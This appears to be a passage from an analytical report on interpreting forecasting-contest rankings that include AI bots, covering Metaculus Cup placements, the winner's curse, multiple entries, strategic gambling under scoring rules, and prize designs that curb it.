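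Recomputing the results without disputed questions takes almost no work and shows whether a ranking depends on them. But people dispute answers that surprise them or lose them money, so leaving these questions out can bias the results in the same way as annulment. Organisers should decide which questions are doubtful before they see any scores, and publish the ranking with and without them.

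## What a high rank proves: bots in the Metaculus Cup and other open contests

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. People and bots answer the same questions and appear in the same ranking. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's election or whether the US would attack Iran. Bots can't win prizes, but Metaculus (2026) recommends the Cup to developers as a way to compare their bots with people.

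| Cup | Bot | Place | Place among frequent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Metaculus's own, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | The same bot | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Metaculus's own, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Companies that specialise in forecasting have done better. Mantic came fourth in fall 2025, and Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people. On 22 August 2026, while the summer Cup was still running, de Neufville reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first. A month earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup.

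### Thirty-seventh of 551, or of 51

In summer 2025 Metaculus's bot placed in the top 7% of all entrants, but it beat only 14 of the 50 other frequent participants, meaning those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone ahead of it was a frequent participant. Rankings by total points tend to produce this pattern because someone who answers five questions can rarely collect as many points as someone who answers fifty.

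The size of the whole field is therefore a poor guide to how well a bot did. Between fall 2025 and spring 2026 the field doubled, mostly because more people joined who answered few questions. Metaculus's entry moved from the top 4% to the top 3%, even though the share of frequent participants it beat fell from 46% to 40%. Mantic's fourth place put it ahead of 99% of all entrants and about 93% of the frequent ones, which is still very good.

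Frequent participants are probably more motivated and skilled than the average visitor, so they are the right comparison for a claim about serious forecasters. Neither count is ideal for a claim about ordinary people, because casual entrants lose mostly by leaving questions unanswered.

### What fifty questions can show

The top five on 20 August were close together.

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
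|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

Ben Shindel was 40 points behind the leader, and one different forecast could have put him ahead. If he had given 90% instead of 60% to a single event that happened, and held that forecast throughout, he would have gained 100 × ln(0.90/0.60), or about 41 points.

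The spring 2026 bot tournament gives a rough idea of how much luck affects a total score. Judging from the confidence intervals there, a leading bot's peer score, which compares its log score with everyone else's, had a standard deviation of about 37 points across questions. If Cup scores varied as much, a total over fifty questions would have a standard error of 37 × √50, or about 260 points. First and fifth place were 128 points apart. Cup scores may vary somewhat less, because Metaculus usually averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, but they would have to vary far less for these places to be strong evidence of a difference in skill.

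The turnover between seasons also suggests that rank depends a lot on luck. By July, only two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the summer's top ten, and the bot Preseen-Chestnut was down in 40th place. Metaculus's Gemini bot rose from 37th to 23rd between two seasons while using the same model.

The Cup partly rewards stamina, because late forecasts usually earn fewer points. A bot can answer at once and check for news every day. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes its agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do that for one question out of fifty. This extra work is valuable to a customer, but it means a bot can outrank a person with better judgment.

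### Betting to finish first

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but a ranking rewards finishing ahead of other people. In the earlier example of twenty questions that all depend on one election, an entrant who gives one candidate a 100% chance of winning has an expected Brier score of 0.5, which is worse than an honest entrant's 0.25. But that entrant still beats every honest rival half the time, so fifty honest entrants would share first place only in the other half of cases.

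The gambler's forecasts don't need to be extreme. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Entrants forecast a long series of flips of the second coin. An honest entrant who doesn't know how the hidden coin landed forecasts a 50% chance of heads for each flip. A gambler assumes it landed one way and forecasts either two-thirds for every flip or one-third for every flip.

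| Forecast for heads | Log score per flip if heads is likelier | Log score per flip if tails is likelier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| One-third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| One-half | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecast has the best score averaged over both possible biases of the coin, but whichever way the coin is biased, one of the gamblers has a better expected score. The entrant who always says 67% beats the honest one about 41% of the time over twenty flips and almost half the time over hundreds. An organiser looking for reckless forecasts would find nothing odd about an entrant who kept saying 67%.

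The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, admitted to structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of trying to get each one right, and tried to avoid answers that many rivals had given. An entrant who wants to come first can therefore do better by backing the less likely outcome. Suppose one event decides a contest, the favourite has a 60% chance, and 90 entrants have backed it while 10 have backed the alternative. If everyone who backs the correct outcome has an equal chance of first place, a newcomer who backs the favourite wins with probability 0.6/91, or 0.7%, compared with 0.4/11, or 3.6%, for one who backs the alternative.

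It is unclear whether language models do anything like this on purpose, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that they are consistent enough to keep it up. But the same effect can arise without any strategy. If models differ in which party they favour, those that favoured the winner will look very good after an election. The top model is then likely to be one that was overconfident in the right direction.

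### The winner's curse

The winner of a noisy contest has usually been lucky as well as good, so the winning score tends to overstate the winner's skill. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The top ten that Metaculus published for the spring 2026 bot tournament show how large the effect can be.

| Bot | Questions answered | Total | Average | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
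| GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 5,442 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 5,293 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| SynapseSeer | 296 | 4,993 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| manticAI | 293 | 4,690 | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 4,162 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| cassi | 289 | 4,093 | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| pgodzinai | 297 | 4,002 | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 |
| CumulativeBot | 246 | 3,942 | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |
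| mmBot | 290 | 3,816 | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| jonahSingerbot | 270 | 3,750 | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

Metaculus puts the typical width of these intervals at about 8.5 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.2. If ten bots were equally good and their luck was independent, their averages would also have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the actual figure is 2.15. The best and worst such bots would differ by about 6.8 points on average, and the actual difference was 5.7.

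Luck alone could produce a table like this one, but differences in skill probably contributed too. The bots answered mostly the same questions, and luck that affects all of them equally doesn't widen the gaps between them. Metaculus concludes only that none of the ten is clearly better than the others.

By the same reasoning as for ForecastBench's top systems, the best of ten equally good bots would on average score about 3.4 points above its true level. GreeneiBot2 scored 3.0 points above the average of the ten. Against the same field on new questions, it would probably score below 18.9, and a reasonable guess is between 16 and 19.

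The curse matters much less to the claim that these bots are good. The lowest end of any interval is 9.2, far above the average bot's score of zero. Metaculus picked the bot team using the questions that the professionals didn't answer. On the 99 questions that the professionals did answer, six of the team's ten members were again among the ten best bots. Ten bots picked at random from the 173 in the tournament would include, on average, fewer than one of the ten best. The ranking was therefore a good way to find a group of strong bots, but not to order the bots within it. One of the four that fell out of the top ten was laertes, which led the Cup in August.

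Replacing ranks with scores helps only partly. Metaculus (2025) asked its users to predict the ratio between the best bot's score in the summer Cup and the scores of the top five participants. Unlike a rank, this ratio shows how far ahead or behind the bot is. But it still uses whichever bot does best, so it includes that bot's good luck.

### Many entries from one developer

A developer can exploit the same luck by entering several bots. If they are all equally good, with independent luck and a standard error of 2.2 points, the best one will look better than it is by these amounts:

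| Number of entries | Average overstatement for the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points |
| 60 | 5.1 points |

Picking the best of several entries overstates a bot's skill less when the entries make similar mistakes, as variants of one bot usually do. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Preseen's second and fifth places in the spring probably owe little to this overstatement, because two entries give only a small advantage and both did well. It matters more for claims about the best of Metaculus's own bots. There were more than sixty of these in the spring, although many used weak models that had no real chance of coming first.

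Several entries are much more powerful when the developer coordinates them. In the election example, one gambler has a perfect score half the time. If two entries bet on opposite candidates, one of them is certain to have a perfect score. Covering every combination of outcomes takes eight entries for three such events and 1,024 for ten.

Metaculus allows each user only one prize-eligible bot in its bot tournaments, which removes most of the financial reason to enter several. Other contests are less strict. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* invited people to enter a bot in addition to their own account. It had a $10,000 prize pool and ranked entrants on a single snapshot of their forecasts, taken on 17 January. A second entry doesn't help much when the questions are varied, but it would if they all depended on one election.

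No entry rule can prevent ten developers from separately entering near-copies of the same public template. Luck will help the best of those copies as much as if one person had entered all ten, so an analyst has to allow for the number of similar entries, whoever owns them.

### Totals, averages and minimum participation

Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which stops them from winning with a few lucky answers but also penalizes them for missing questions. In the spring, Preseen-Chestnut answered 228 of the 297 questions and finished fifth. At the same average score, it would have earned 5,422 points on all 297, 20 fewer than the winner, so its rank was due more to its missing answers than to the quality of its forecasts.

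As a compromise, Metaculus could rank bots by average score but require them to answer at least 75% of the questions. That would exclude winstonBot, which had a top-five average but answered only 137 questions. Chestnut, which answered five more than the minimum, would then come second among the ten bots in the table. But entrants could choose which quarter of the questions to skip. Suppose a bot's expected score is 24 points per question on three-quarters of the questions and zero on the rest. Its expected average is 18 if it answers everything and 24 if it skips the rest. If Metaculus ranked by total score, the bot would gain nothing by skipping them.

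Raising the minimum share of questions that forecasters must answer reduces what they can gain by choosing which ones to answer. ForecastBench's 95% requirement leaves little to gain this way, but it would exclude nearly everyone from a contest like the Cup, where people take part in their spare time. For the Cup, it seems best to keep basing the official ranking on total scores and to publish average scores with intervals for everyone who answers a minimum share of the questions.

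### Prizes that discourage gambling

A winner-take-all prize encourages gambling the most, because second place earns no more than last. Metaculus's bot tournaments encourage it less, because they base prizes on the square of each bot's total score. According to Metaculus, the winner in the third quarter of 2024 had 3,833 points and received $4,477, while the runner-up had 3,424 points and received $3,572. With a winner-take-all prize, the 409-point lead would have earned the winner the whole $30,000 pool and left the runner-up with nothing.

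Squaring the total still rewards risk to some extent, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. The effect depends on how good the bot is. Suppose gambling lowers a bot's average total by 200 points but doubles the standard deviation from 600 to 1,200. Gambling then raises the expected square if the bot would otherwise average less than 2,800 points, and lowers it if the bot would average more.

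| Bot's expected total without gambling | Expected square without gambling | Expected square with gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.4 million | 24.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 2.1 million |

Gambling loses the strong bot money but raises the weak bot's winnings by about half. The weak bot would still gain if negative totals earned nothing. Making prizes directly proportional to points would largely remove this incentive, but it would also give more of the money to mediocre bots.

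None of this affects the Cup, where bots can't win money. But a company that sells forecasts benefits from the publicity of a high place, and that publicity is closer to a winner-take-all prize, because few people will read about a bot that came 14th.

### Separate seasons and named entries

A gambler with a 50% chance of winning each contest has only a 12.5% chance of winning three in a row. Testing over several periods therefore reduces both the reward for gambling and the effect of ordinary luck. Paleka and colleagues add that the periods must not all depend on the same event, such as one election, because a single lucky guess would then win all three contests.

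Metaculus's community forecast is an example of a good long-run record. It has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016, with an average peer score of 14.8.

Mantic has the most persuasive Cup record of any bot. It finished fourth in fall 2025 and in the top ten in spring 2026, and it was fifth in August. The later two seasons are a fresh test for anyone who singled out Mantic after its first result, which alone could have been luck in a large field. If about fifty frequent participants were equally good, a given one would have roughly a 4% chance of being in the top ten in both later seasons. The August standings were provisional. Mantic may also have changed its system between seasons, so its record is evidence about the company's forecasting more than about any one version of its bot.

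Naming the entry beforehand is the most direct remedy for the winner's curse, because nobody can pick the luckiest entrant afterwards. The Cup already does this with people. For fall 2026, Metaculus (2026) named Kiko Llaneras as a guest forecaster and promised to add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the community forecast beats him. The summer guest was Dylan Matthews, and according to a Metaculus (2026) question page, the spring guest won. Metaculus could run the same contest with a named bot.

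Naming an entry in advance removes the bias from choosing a winner, but only more questions reduce the noise, and one season of such a contest would still be short. By the earlier sample-size formula, the smallest gap that fifty questions can reliably detect is about 7 points per question if the two sides' forecasts are as close as those of the bot and pro teams in spring 2026, and about 17 if they differ as much as they did in 2025.

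The number of chances the bots get also matters. The Metaculus question *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?* had a community forecast of 98%, and the reasons listed for it include "One AI victory suffices". A bot team exactly as good as the professionals would have a 50% chance of winning each season and an 87.5% chance of winning at least one of the next three. Even a weaker team, with a 20% chance each season, would have an 87% chance of winning at least one in nine.
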